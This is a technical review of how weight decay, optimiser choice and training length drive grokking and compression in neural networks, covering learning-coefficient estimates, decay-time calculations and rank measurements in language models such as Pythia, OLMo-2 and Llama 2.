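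Adam causes another problem. Multiplying one ReLU layer by a constant and dividing the next by it leaves the network's function unchanged, but Adam treats the two sets of weights differently. Shirodkar started two runs from equivalent weights, and after twelve Adam steps they were no longer equivalent, with a relative discrepancy of about 1.3 per cent. With a version of Adam modified to update equivalent weights equivalently, the discrepancy was no larger than rounding error. His theorems about slopes along a training path do not cover ordinary Adam.

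### Estimating c by sampling

Exact values of c are known for only a few kinds of model, so most studies estimate it. The usual estimator, from Lau and colleagues, starts at the trained weights w₀ and samples nearby settings with probability proportional to e^(−nβL), where β is usually 1/log n. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w₀).

The samples spread further in directions where the loss rises slowly. In a direction where the loss is quadratic, the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average, which adds ½ to the estimate. A quartic direction adds ¼, and a flat one adds nothing. Researchers draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes small gradient steps, adds random noise to each, and pulls the weights gently back towards w₀.

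The estimator assumes that w₀ is a local minimum of the loss. A network trained with weight decay is not at a minimum of the data loss, since decay leaves a small residual. The sampler can then reach settings with a lower loss than w₀, which lowers the estimate.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on linear networks with known c and up to about 100 million parameters. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant share of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Versions of SGLD that rescale each weight's step, as Adam does, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

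The errors also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical fitting points but consistently low ones at the most degenerate points. The rescaled versions gave estimates that were too high at typical points. Either bias could exaggerate the fall in c when a network moves from a typical point to a more degenerate one.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) compared estimates of c from plain SGLD with the theoretical values for linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units. The theory gives c = 100r − 0.5r², and the curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r², so the estimates had the right shape but were about 13 per cent too low. The experiment varied width and rank together, so it does not test how c changes when a wide network becomes low-rank.

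His estimates for polynomials were also below the theoretical value, which is about half the degree. One possible reason is that high powers of numbers below 1 hardly affect the output, so 500 examples barely constrain their coefficients, which can then vary almost freely during sampling and add little to the estimate. This is likelier than his suggestion that restricting the inputs to an interval lets different coefficients give the same function, because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

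### The learning coefficient during grokking

Cullen and colleagues estimated c throughout grokking in two-layer networks that square the input to each hidden unit. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. On average, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The estimate closely tracked the validation loss, even though the sampler used only training data.

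They also measured the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's curvatures. It peaked along with c before the networks generalised, and both then fell. After validation accuracy levelled off, c kept falling to a plateau while the trace rose. The networks were becoming more degenerate in some directions and sharper in others, and a single measure of flatness would not show both changes.

Cullen and colleagues attribute this late change partly to weight decay. With their learning rate of 0.0001 and λ of 0.00001, the decay time is a billion steps. If they used decoupled decay, it would hardly have altered the weights in a run of ordinary length, and something else must have lowered c. An L2 penalty inside Adam could act faster, because Adam enlarges it when the other gradients are small.

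Their formulas do not predict the fall either. For a generalising network with K hidden units and modulus p, they derive c = K(3p − 1)/2, which is about 80,900 here. For the memorising solution, they derive a value between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, or about 2,800 to 27,100. The generalising solution is therefore more complex by these formulas, whereas the theory requires it to be simpler. The comparison is uneven because the memorising formula leaves out the parameters of the first layer, which it treats as frozen. Cullen and colleagues note that a network with fewer distinct hidden units would have a smaller c. The generalising network would need fewer than about 344 distinct units out of 1,024 to get below 27,100. Their measurements do confirm that the final c grows linearly with both K and p.

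Lakkapragada credits an earlier project on modular addition with finding linear growth with p in networks that generalise. In a network that memorises, c should grow more like p², since the number of sums to store grows that fast. If so, the generalising solution's advantage grows with p, even where the formulas for one value of p are hard to compare.

Lakkapragada asked whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. He based his hypothesis on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which says that a reaction's rate depends exponentially on its activation energy. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the pairs, and 168 of them grokked. The logarithm of the delay changed with the free energy difference in the direction he expected, but the fit was weak. In a second test, on 60 very small networks that pass through several sudden changes, the sign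 of the slope depended on how he identified the changes.

A weak fit is unsurprising because the Arrhenius law concerns the height of the barrier between two states, not the difference between them. Lakkapragada lists measuring such barriers as future work. The decay time, which the norm-separation delay law relies on, is a much better predictor.

He also mentions an unpublished counterexample from a task of fitting sine waves. A wide ReLU network that memorised the training data had a smaller c than a linear model that was built from the right frequencies and generalised. The ReLU network had so many redundant parameters that its solution was highly degenerate. A smaller c may therefore be a poor guide to generalisation when the two solutions come from different architectures.

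Falls in c also occur outside grokking. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate of c in small transformers, including a language model. It rose during most stages of training and fell during some, and Cullen and colleagues say the changes in the language model corresponded to new linguistic abilities. Since c can fall at one stage and rise at another, a network need not go through one accumulation phase followed by one compression phase.

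### From Bayesian posteriors to SGD and Adam

The main argument for applying the theory to training is that SGD is noisy. Cullen and colleagues cite 2017 work showing that SGD with a constant learning rate often approximates sampling from a posterior. If that held throughout training, a network would spend most of its time in regions of low free energy and eventually leave a memorising solution for a generalising one with a smaller c.

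The approximation is weakest after a network has fitted its data, which is the case that matters here, because little batch noise is left. The noise that weight decay sustains may differ across directions and may not behave like the noise in a Langevin sampler. Wang and Jacot's one-way jumps are also quite unlike posterior sampling, in which a network would move both ways.

A posterior also has no time scale. It gives the share of time that an ideal sampler would spend in each region in the long run, but reaching those proportions could take far longer than any training run. Even samplers designed to draw from the posterior are not guaranteed to reach them. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the standard convergence theorems require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with the weights. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the theorems don't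 apply to networks with two or more layers, and the basic Langevin method can diverge. It is an open problem why the samplers still give useful local estimates.

Adam is further from the theory than SGD because it rescales the gradient and the noise separately for each weight. AdamW also adds a decay that does not correspond to an ordinary L2 penalty. Cullen and colleagues describe completing the link between posteriors and stochastic optimisers as an open problem. Until that is done, a measured fall in c is evidence that a network has reached a more degenerate solution, but not that it did so because a Bayesian learner would prefer that solution. In the two-matrix example, the slow drift under weight decay would produce the same fall, and this explanation also predicts how the time taken depends on η and λ.

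## Under what conditions does compression never begin?

Compression never begins if nothing changes a network's weights after it has fitted its data, or if weight decay is so strong that the network cannot learn the features a simpler solution needs. Many other failed runs ended too soon. Test accuracy stays low in all these cases, so telling them apart requires a longer run or a theory of how long compression should take.

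Most of the evidence comes from counting how many networks grok, because few studies measured norms or ranks in runs that failed. Grokking is an imperfect stand-in for compression, since Mehendale and Chopra trained networks that grokked with almost no fall in rank.

### Features that the residual strengthens

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed theory, for networks trained with squared error and an L2 penalty. In this theory, the small residual that weight decay leaves after fitting strengthens the features needed to fit the targets, while decay weakens them.

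The reduced equations follow one pattern of outputs across the training examples, such as one frequency in modular addition. Let y be the amount of this pattern in the targets and e the residual along it. The feature strength k measures how readily a small change in the weights moves the outputs along the pattern. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms,

de/dt = −(k + 2ρ)e − 2ρy

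dk/dt = −ae − 2ρk.

The loss multiplies half the sum of squared errors by a factor N, and the normalised decay ρ is λ/N. Time t is ηN times the number of steps, so ρt is ηλ times the number of steps, which is the number of decay times elapsed. The coefficient a measures how strongly the residual e changes the feature. Decay keeps the output slightly short of its target, which makes e negative, so the term −ae raises k if a is positive.

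Pracher and colleagues assume that a is positive and nearly constant, and that the pattern hardly mixes with others. The equations then have one equilibrium at which k is not negative:

k = √(ρ² + ay) − ρ and e = −2ρk/a.

If y is zero, k falls to zero, so decay removes features that the targets do not depend on. If y is positive, the feature remains.

When decay is weak, e settles much faster than k changes. Replacing e with its settled value, −2ρy/(k + 2ρ), gives

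dk/dt = 2ρ(ay/(k + 2ρ) − k).

Suppose ay = 1 and the network generalises once k reaches 0.5. The equilibrium value of k is 0.5 when ρ = 0.75, so with stronger decay k never reaches 0.5. With very weak decay, k takes ¼ ln(0.9975/0.75), or about 0.07 decay times, to grow from 0.05 to 0.5. The table gives the results for other values of ρ.

| Normalised decay ρ | k at equilibrium | Decay times to reach k = 0.5 | Time t to reach k = 0.5 |
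|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.74 | 0.504 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | never | never |

At a fixed learning rate, t is proportional to the number of steps. As decay gets stronger, generalisation therefore happens sooner, then later, and eventually not at all. (The times for larger ρ are rough, because e no longer settles much faster than k changes.) Two runs with ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.8 that both stop at t = 5 will not have generalised. The first would have done so with about 50% more training, but the second never would.

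The theory also explains how smooth growth in k can produce a sudden jump in test accuracy. Each test example switches to the correct answer at its own value of k, so accuracy rises sharply if many examples switch at similar values.

### Two grids of trained networks

Pracher and colleagues tested the predictions on addition modulo 23. They trained a one-hidden-layer network at 84 learning rates and 90 decay coefficients, with 24,000 steps per run. The outcomes fell into the predicted regions. Networks memorised without grokking when ηλ was small and grokked in a broad band above that. They could not fit the data, or lost their fit, when decay was too strong or the learning rate too high. At weak decay, the boundary between memorising and grokking lay near ηλ = 0.00011, so a run had to last about 2.6 decay times to grok.

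A second grid, with 42 learning rates and 45 decay coefficients, used a one-block transformer trained for 60,000 steps. The transformer does not meet the theory's assumptions, but the map looked similar, with a boundary at about one decay time. Among the networks that grokked, the median time to reach 80 per cent test accuracy was 0.92 decay times.

These grids are better evidence for the dependence on ηλ than for the mechanism. Pracher and colleagues fitted the boundary curves to the outcomes and did not measure k in these runs. In the best fit for the first grid, k grows by only 0.03 per cent between fitting and generalising, and changes 25 times more slowly than the equations imply. The fitted cutoff for generalising, λ = 0.0007, is also the strongest decay included in the fit. Each grid used a single random seed, and the only curve they fitted for the transformer was the inverse relation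 between η and λ.

The limit on the learning rate is approximate too, because its formula treats the features as fixed. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) shows that such formulas can be inaccurate. In a ReLU network with η and λ both at 0.02, the largest curvature of the loss settled near 80, although the usual formula puts the stability limit at 99.98. Training still oscillated as it normally does at the limit of stability.

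Timing alone cannot show that features are changing, because Kim derived the same time scale for linear models with fixed features. Pracher and colleagues therefore altered the features directly in 40 pairs of networks learning addition modulo 97. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 steps, an extra penalty pushed the kernel of one network in each pair towards that of a separately trained network. These networks reached 50 per cent test accuracy at step 13,500 on average, compared with step 20,200 for their partners. This agrees with the prediction that a larger starting k shortens the delay, but the penalty may also have passed on other things the trained network had learnt.

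### Zero decay and runs that end too soon

Without weight decay (ρ = 0), the dynamics in both equations stop once the residual reaches zero. But a network may already have generalised by then, so zero decay does not rule out grokking.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) measured this in a transformer with only 11,856 parameters, trained to add digits modulo 10 on 80 of the 100 possible pairs. A run counted as grokking if test accuracy reached 70 per cent. The run lengths in the table follow from the learning rate of 0.003 and the limit of 1,200 to 1,500 passes through the data.

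| λ | Longest run in decay times | Runs that grokked | Average best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | about 0.2 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | about 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | about 20 | 0% | 2% |

Ootani reports ten runs per setting, which cannot produce a rate of 27 per cent, but the figure matches a larger set in which 81 of 300 runs grokked. In any case, the difference between 20 and 27 per cent is within the noise. A weight decay of 0.01 had no detectable effect, which is unsurprising because the runs lasted only a fifth of a decay time.

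A single failed run is weak evidence that a network cannot generalise. When Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, and so the order in which the computer added numbers, 49 of 300 runs switched from grokking to failing or the reverse, though the overall rate of grokking hardly changed.

A sweep in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* covers a wider range of decay, with ten runs per setting and η = 0.001. No run grokked at λ = 0.001 or 0.01. At λ = 0.01 the squared norm fell by only about a fifth after memorisation, and at 0.001 it rose slightly. All runs with λ between 0.1 and 1 grokked. Their delay between memorising and grokking ranged from about 1,000 to 12,000 steps, but measured in decay times it was 1.0 to 1.3. This pattern suggests the runs with weaker decay had not trained for long enough.

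Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, estimated the lower boundary from 210 runs of a four-layer transformer, at λ = 0.0158. An appendix relates the boundary to the length of training, T. It assumes that a network groks only if its weight norm covers 99 per cent of the distance to its final value within that time, which gives

λ = 4.6/(ηκT),

where κ is a fitted factor for how much faster the norm falls than under decay alone. On this account, doubling the length of training would halve the boundary, so networks just below it have stopped too soon.

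With κ = 18.6 the formula gives 0.0124, close to the measured boundary. But κ ranged from 8.1 to 19.2 across five seeds, and requiring 95 per cent instead of 99 lowers the estimate to 0.0081. Verma calls the calculation a consistency check. It may also use the wrong units for T, which is set to 20,000 passes through the data. Each pass takes nine or ten steps, so if the formula requires T in steps, much of κ may be a conversion factor.

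Verma also proves a simple result about when a true lower threshold exists. Suppose training minimises the loss plus λ times complexity. If the memorising solution's loss is 0.1 lower than the general rule's but its complexity is 50 higher, its total is lower whenever λ is below 0.1/50, or 0.002, however long training lasts. In modular arithmetic, the general rule fits every training example, so the difference in loss is close to zero, and almost any positive decay should eventually favour the rule. Wrong labels increase that difference because the rule does not fit them. The proof compares finished solutions and does not show that training can move between them.

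### Decay that prevents learning

Strong decay can stop a network from fitting its data or erase a fit it has already found. Ootani's networks with λ = 1 had an average best test accuracy of 2 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. In the *Norm-Separation* sweep, at λ = 2, three of ten runs grokked, after about 87 decay times; at λ = 5, none did. One network trained by Pracher and colleagues reached 95 per cent training accuracy but ended at 20 per cent.

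The limit also depends on network size. At λ = 1, Verma's transformer with 820,000 parameters grokked reliably, while in one with 85 million parameters every attention head ended up with the same pattern.

A limit on λ transfers between experiments only if they scale the loss in the same way. The loss for the one-hidden-layer network in the first grid averages the squared error over 8,464 output values, so ρ is 4,232 times λ. The network lost its fit at about λ = 0.0008, which is far below a limit of 2, but ρ was about 3.5 at that boundary.

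Verma proves that weight decay has an upper limit when training minimises a penalised loss. If the training loss of every possible solution lies between zero and M, λ above M/ε rules out any solution whose complexity exceeds the minimum by ε or more. This proof does not apply directly to AdamW. Pracher and colleagues also predict a narrow band just below the fitting limit, between about λ = 0.0007 and 0.0008 in their first grid, where a network still fits its data but its features can never grow enough to generalise. They located the band from curves fitted to that grid, so other networks would be a better test of the prediction.

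### Too few examples or random labels

Weight decay can permanently favour memorisation if there are too few examples. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general circuit needs weights of about the same size for any number of examples. Varma and colleagues therefore proposed a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient.

Ootani's harder task, ab + cd modulo 10, has 10,000 possible inputs. With 160 training examples, none of ten runs grokked at λ = 0.01 or 0.1, although the runs at 0.1 could last about four decay times. Teaching the network the intermediate products did not help. With 3,000 examples, all ten runs grokked. However, training was capped by the number of passes through the data, so the larger dataset also allowed almost 19 times as many steps, and part of the difference may come from longer training.

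An older theory separates the effects of too little data from those of too little training time. Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser (1999), in *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, used statistical physics to calculate the equilibrium of a network learning from another network. Without weight decay, the weights grew without limit. With weak decay, a single unit could settle into either a state with large weights and high error or one with small weights and low error.

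Only the large-weight state existed when the rescaled dataset size was below 12. The small-weight state became more favourable at about 15, but the large-weight state stayed locally stable up to about 21.6, so a network could stay stuck with large weights between those values. Simulations of the single unit confirmed both states. The transition disappeared when weight decay was stronger. The theory describes noisy training in equilibrium, so it doesn't predict how many training steps the transition takes.

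With random labels there is no rule to learn, so compression cannot raise test accuracy. It may still occur, because weight decay shrinks directions that are not needed to memorise the labels, although memorising them may take many directions. Verma trained 15 networks on random labels but reports only how much their attention heads differed, so it is unclear whether norm or rank fell.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

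Even without weight decay, cross-entropy can keep changing a network, but rounding can stop it. The softmax function turns a network's scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by their sum. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one scores 17 higher. Scaled so that the right answer's exponential is 1, the wrong answer's is e^(−17), or about 0.00000004, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds their sum to 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the gradient that would raise the right answer's score disappears.

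Prieto and colleagues (2025) call this failure softmax collapse. According to Ootani's summary of their work, it prevents unregularised networks from grokking on grokking tasks. A numerically stabilised version of softmax fixes the problem, so these networks are capable of generalising. Weight decay can also help, since it limits how large the scores grow. In Ootani's own measurements, by contrast, thread count changed which runs grokked without lowering the overall rate.

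### Layers that ignore the size of their weights

Many transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale vectors to a standard size. If such a layer directly follows a weight matrix W, doubling W does not change the layer's output. The residual in Pracher and colleagues' theory arises because decay shrinks the network's outputs. If a network's outputs do not depend on the size of any of its weight matrices, decay leaves no such residual and their mechanism does not operate.

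Decay then acts through the effective learning rate. Changing the size of W does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to W, and its length is inversely proportional to ‖W‖. A gradient step therefore turns W through an angle proportional to η/‖W‖². Because the step is perpendicular, it also makes W longer, while decay makes it shorter. If the gradient has length s/‖W‖, each step adds η²s²/‖W‖² to the squared norm and decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². These balance when

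‖W‖⁴ = ηs²/(2λ).

The norm therefore settles at a value proportional to (η/λ)^(1/4), so the effective learning rate η/‖W‖² becomes √(2ηλ)/s, which doubles when λ quadruples.

Li, Wang and Yu (2022), in *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, prove that SGD on such a loss stops depending on its starting point within about 1/(ηλ) steps, up to logarithmic factors, provided that the solutions that fit the data form a connected, smooth surface and the gradient noise pushes in every direction along it. Without decay, the network follows the same course much more slowly, because W keeps growing and the effective learning rate keeps falling. When η and λ are both small, progress that takes one, two or three decay times with decay takes about 13, 745 or 41,000 decay times without it. A run without decay could still change in principle, but in practice it would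 look frozen. The theorem concerns movement driven by noise and does not show that rank falls.

Mingyu Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, argues that ordinary decay has no effect in scale-invariant layers once the network has memorised its data, because decay changes only the size of the weight matrix W and the gradients that could change its direction have vanished. Li's alternative subtracts the same amount from every singular value, much as spectral weight decay does, but makes that amount proportional to the size of the matrix.

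Li compared low-rank decay with ordinary decay in a two-layer transformer with normalised queries and keys, trained on 40 per cent of the pairs in addition modulo 97. Low-rank decay brought test accuracy above 95 per cent within 3,000 steps, while ordinary decay left it below 50 per cent. With low-rank decay, the stable rank of the query and key matrices, which Li calls effective rank, fell from about 35 to 3 in the first 500 steps, while with ordinary decay it stayed near 25. Low-rank decay also produced grokking with less data and over a wider range of λ.

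The study is a preliminary draft, and Li acknowledges that it lacks results over several seeds and does not establish that the fall in rank caused generalisation. The two kinds of decay also acted on different weights, since ordinary decay applied to every weight matrix, including the embeddings, while low-rank decay applied only to the attention and feed-forward matrices.

Ordinary decay may have needed more time. If η was 0.001, as in many of these experiments, the strongest decay tested (λ = 0.05) has a decay time of 20,000 steps. Ordinary decay also keeps some effect as long as any gradient remains. As W shrinks, the effective learning rate under plain gradient descent rises by a factor of e², or about 7, per decay time, so even a tiny gradient can eventually change W's direction.

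### Scaling laws for grokking time

Several studies from 2026 propose power laws for how long grokking takes. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives a delay proportional to 1/λ and 1/η under AdamW, given assumptions about how the weights contract. In 39 well-fitted runs, the contraction was close to exponential, but at 0.24 times the rate expected for plain SGD. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) fits a law to 297 two-hidden-layer networks that grokked on modular addition or division, mostly with one seed per setting.

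The table gives the exponents of λ and η in each study. The figure for the *Norm-Separation* sweep comes from comparing its average times at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

| Study | Power of λ | Power of η | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pracher and colleagues | −1 | −1 | derived with approximations, consistent with two grids |
| *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* | −1 | −1 | derived under assumptions |
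| *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | −0.78 | not varied in this sweep | measured |
| Verma | −0.76, applied to λ − 0.0158 | not varied | measured |
| Kataria | −0.64 | −0.50 | measured |

A tenfold increase in λ makes grokking ten times faster if the power is −1, but only about 4.4 times faster with Kataria's −0.64. Part of the disagreement arises because the measured powers describe the whole run up to grokking, including memorisation, which stronger decay does not speed up. In the *Norm-Separation* sweep, subtracting the time spent memorising changes the power from −0.78 to about −1.1.

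The amount of data mattered more in Kataria's fit than either η or λ. Grokking time was proportional to the training fraction raised to the power −2.04, so doubling the fraction made grokking about four times faster. Doubling the network's width made it only 1.2 times faster. The basic law explained 73 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) proposes that networks grok when their weight norm falls to a critical value. At λ = 3, the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the grokking time varied sevenfold. But the critical value was about 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3, so it is not a fixed property of the network. The critical value may partly reflect the norm at which decay and the loss gradient balance. Kataria instead conjectures that the threshold is relative,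 at 0.3 to 0.5 times the norm at memorisation. The median ratio in 14 runs was 0.42, but the middle half of the runs ranged from 0.31 to 0.54.

Kataria also conjectures that below about λ = 1, memorisation is stable and longer training cannot produce grokking. This cannot hold as stated, because some networks grokked at λ = 0.1, although fewer than 60 per cent did, compared with nearly all at λ = 1 or above. Too little training does not easily explain the failures, because a network counted as a failure only if it had not grokked by step 150,000, which is at least 15 decay times at every setting tested. The amount of training data, which varied from 30 to 97 per cent of the possible examples, is a likelier cause.

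## Does language-model pretraining reach the compression phase?

Single-pass pretraining probably does not reach a compression phase like the one in grokking. Across checkpoints of the Pythia language models, the estimated learning coefficient c rises with training, whereas compression should lower it. However, parts of a language model can compress while the rest is still accumulating. Late in training, the activations of several models vary along fewer directions, and strong weight decay lowers the rank of some attention products.

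Shirodkar makes a broad form of the claim, about every single-pass run, and a narrow form, about only compute-optimal runs. Compute-optimal runs divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data to reach the lowest loss, which usually means about 20 tokens of text per parameter. In his account, compression begins when training continues well past the point where the network has fitted its data, and a single-pass run ends too early for that. This is his interpretation and does not follow from his theorems.

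### Counting decay times

A run might fail to compress because it is too short for weight decay to have much effect. With a constant η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, ηλ times the number of steps is 3, so a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to about 5 per cent of its starting size. Real runs lower the learning rate during training. If η follows a cosine curve from its peak down to a tenth of it, the average is 55 per cent of the peak, and the product falls to 1.65.

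Meta's published recipe for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has a peak η of 0.0003, a warm-up of 2,000 steps, cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, and λ = 0.1. Training on 2 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes 500,000 steps. The table compares this run with one that uses the same recipe but stops at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Run | Steps | Decay times | Share of an undriven weight remaining |
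|---|---|---|---|
| Constant η | 100,000 | 3.0 | 5% |
| Cosine schedule | 100,000 | 1.65 | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B, 20 tokens per parameter | 35,000 | 0.57 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B, as trained (286 tokens per parameter) | 500,000 | 8.2 | 0.03% |

The compute-optimal run ends before decay has removed even half of the random starting weights, so the narrow form of the claim is plausible on time alone. The actual run lasts eight decay times. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers took between 6.5 and 21 decay times to grok, and those of Pracher and colleagues typically took about one. Eight would therefore be enough for many of these small networks, so lack of time does not establish the broad form of the claim.

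The schedule also puts about three quarters of the 8.2 decay times in the first half of the steps, when the model is still learning quickly. Late in training, when the loss is flatter and compression would be easier to recognise, decay shrinks the weights less at each step.

The best λ tends to fall as runs get longer, so longer runs do not always contain more decay times either. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that λ = 0.6 gave the lowest validation loss for a 1-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. At 140 tokens per parameter, λ = 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1. With the same batch size and learning rates, a run seven times as long would contain the same number of decay times if λ fell from 0.6 to about 0.09.

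### What a steady supply of new text changes

Weight decay still shrinks useless directions when every training example is new. If the model y = abx is trained on a new example at every step, the average gradient depends on the true slope s in the same way as before, so training still tends towards ab = s − λ, or towards zero if s is below λ. Individual gradients stay noisy, but on average they don't counteract weight decay in a direction that doesn't help predict new examples.

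Memorising helps a network much less in single-pass pretraining than in training that repeats its data. When a network sees the same few thousand examples repeatedly, each pass strengthens the weights that store them. In a single pass, each example updates the weights once, and weight decay gradually erases that update unless similar text renews it. Single-pass pretraining may therefore never produce the large memorising solution that decay replaces in grokking.

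Language models do memorise some of their training text in a single pass. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that finished models had lower loss on their training text than on held-out text, and that this gap narrowed steadily as λ increased. Decay therefore reduced how much the models retained about particular examples, although a narrower gap does not imply lower rank.

Varied text also keeps giving the network new things to learn. Rare words and facts may each support a direction only weakly, so the network learns them late. Suppose λ = 0.1 and two products ab both start at 0.01 with balanced factors. If their targets are 0.2 and 0.05, then by time t = 10 (steps multiplied by η) the first grows to about 0.045 and the second shrinks to about 0.003. Accumulation and compression happen in the same model at once, and the total rank depends on which kind of direction is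 more common.

This makes it hard to say when pretraining has "fitted its data". *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) notes that a language model's training loss slowly flattens, whereas the loss of a small image classifier trained for many passes saturates. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, the internal representations began to approach a theoretical bound on compression as the loss flattened. The bound concerns how much information the representations keep about the input, so the weights could still be growing. The result suggests that some kind of compression can begin without a perfect fit.

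### Activations expand and then contract

The clearest phases in pretraining appear in activations. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined checkpoints of OLMo-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia language models. They passed about 10,000 pieces of text through each checkpoint, collected the final-layer activations at the last token, and calculated the effective rank of their covariance matrix. The entropy formula here uses shares of variance, so this measure gives high-variance directions more weight than the version based on singular values does.

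The effective rank collapsed while the learning rate warmed up, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again. The same sequence appeared in the intermediate layers and in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, although OLMo-2 7B may have gone through further expansions and contractions late in training.

During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions matched the frequencies of short word sequences in their training data more and more closely. This match levelled off or weakened slightly during the contraction, when performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, improved most. The order resembles grokking, but accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

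They explain this without weight decay, using a linear model that turns inputs into a few features and then scores many possible tokens. Trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the model first separates the common tokens, then spreads its features over more directions, and finally fits the rare tokens by reusing directions that are already strong. All three phases appear only if some tokens are much more common than others and the model has fewer features than tokens. If the tokens are equally common or the model has enough features, the late contraction disappears. With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the effective rank rises and levels off.

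In the late phase of this model, the effective rank falls because the largest singular value grows faster than the second largest. This can happen without any direction shrinking, so it still counts as accumulation by Shirodkar's definition.

Another test by Li and colleagues suggests that the weaker activation directions remain important in real models. When they kept only the ten strongest directions, the accuracy of OLMo-2 7B on SciQ fell from 97.0 to 15.5 per cent. Removing only those ten left it at 96.6 per cent. If the network had compressed its useful information into a few leading directions, the opposite would have happened.

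### Attention loses rank when decay is strong

Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether the nuclear-norm pressure on attention matters in practice by training language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of English text. They varied λ for the attention matrices separately from λ for the feed-forward layers. They measured rank as the number of largest singular values needed to reach 95 per cent of the nuclear norm.

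Stronger decay gave lower rank in both the query–key and the value–projection products, and even λ = 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. Kobayashi and colleagues followed the GPT-3 recipe, which uses a peak η of 0.0006 and batches of half a million tokens for this model size. Training then takes 20,000 steps, or at most 1.2 decay times at λ = 0.1. At least 30 per cent of the random starting weights would remain, compared with all of them at λ = 0. Some of the difference in rank could therefore come from how much of the starting matrix remained rather than from what the models had learnt.

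The effect on performance depended on how far they raised λ. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| λ in feed-forward layers | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Raising the attention decay to 0.1 helped slightly, but raising it further made results worse by between 0.03 and 0.12 across all the settings Kobayashi and colleagues tried. The standard errors were as high as 0.05, so the smallest of these differences could be noise. Raising the decay in the feed-forward layers continued to improve results up to the highest value tested. They suspect that the pressure towards low rank in attention is an unintended side effect, and they suggest tuning the two decay coefficients separately.

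They also examined the published weights of Llama 2 7B. Corresponding rows of the query and key matrices had nearly equal lengths, and for every head the nuclear norm of the product nearly equalled half the sum of the squared weights. This matches the theory's prediction for 8.2 decay times but is weak evidence of compression, because the equality can hold at any rank, and two random matrices of this very wide shape nearly satisfy it before training starts.

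*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models at 20 tokens per parameter. In these larger models, by contrast, both attention products stayed close to full rank at the usual weight decay of λ = 0.1. Raising λ to 1 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but left the value–projection product at almost full rank. In Llama-2 models, the value–projection product kept its rank up to λ = 1. Above that, its rank collapsed and performance dropped sharply.

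OLMo-2 normalises its queries and keys, so the nuclear-norm theorem does not strictly cover their product. The normalisation cannot explain why rank stayed high, because the value–projection product has none and resisted decay even more. A more likely reason is that the loss gradient supported most of the product's directions.

The released OLMo-2 1B model is the best evidence that longer training alone is not enough to reach the compression phase. It trained on about 4 trillion tokens, or 4,000 per parameter, and its attention matrices are still nearly full rank. If too little training were the only obstacle, their rank should have clearly fallen in a run this long.

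### The output matrix reverses the usual pattern

A language model's output matrix converts its final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that stronger weight decay, over a range from 0.01 to 0.5, consistently preserved a higher effective rank in this matrix. They trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens of the Pile, and varied batch size, learning rate and weight decay one at a time.

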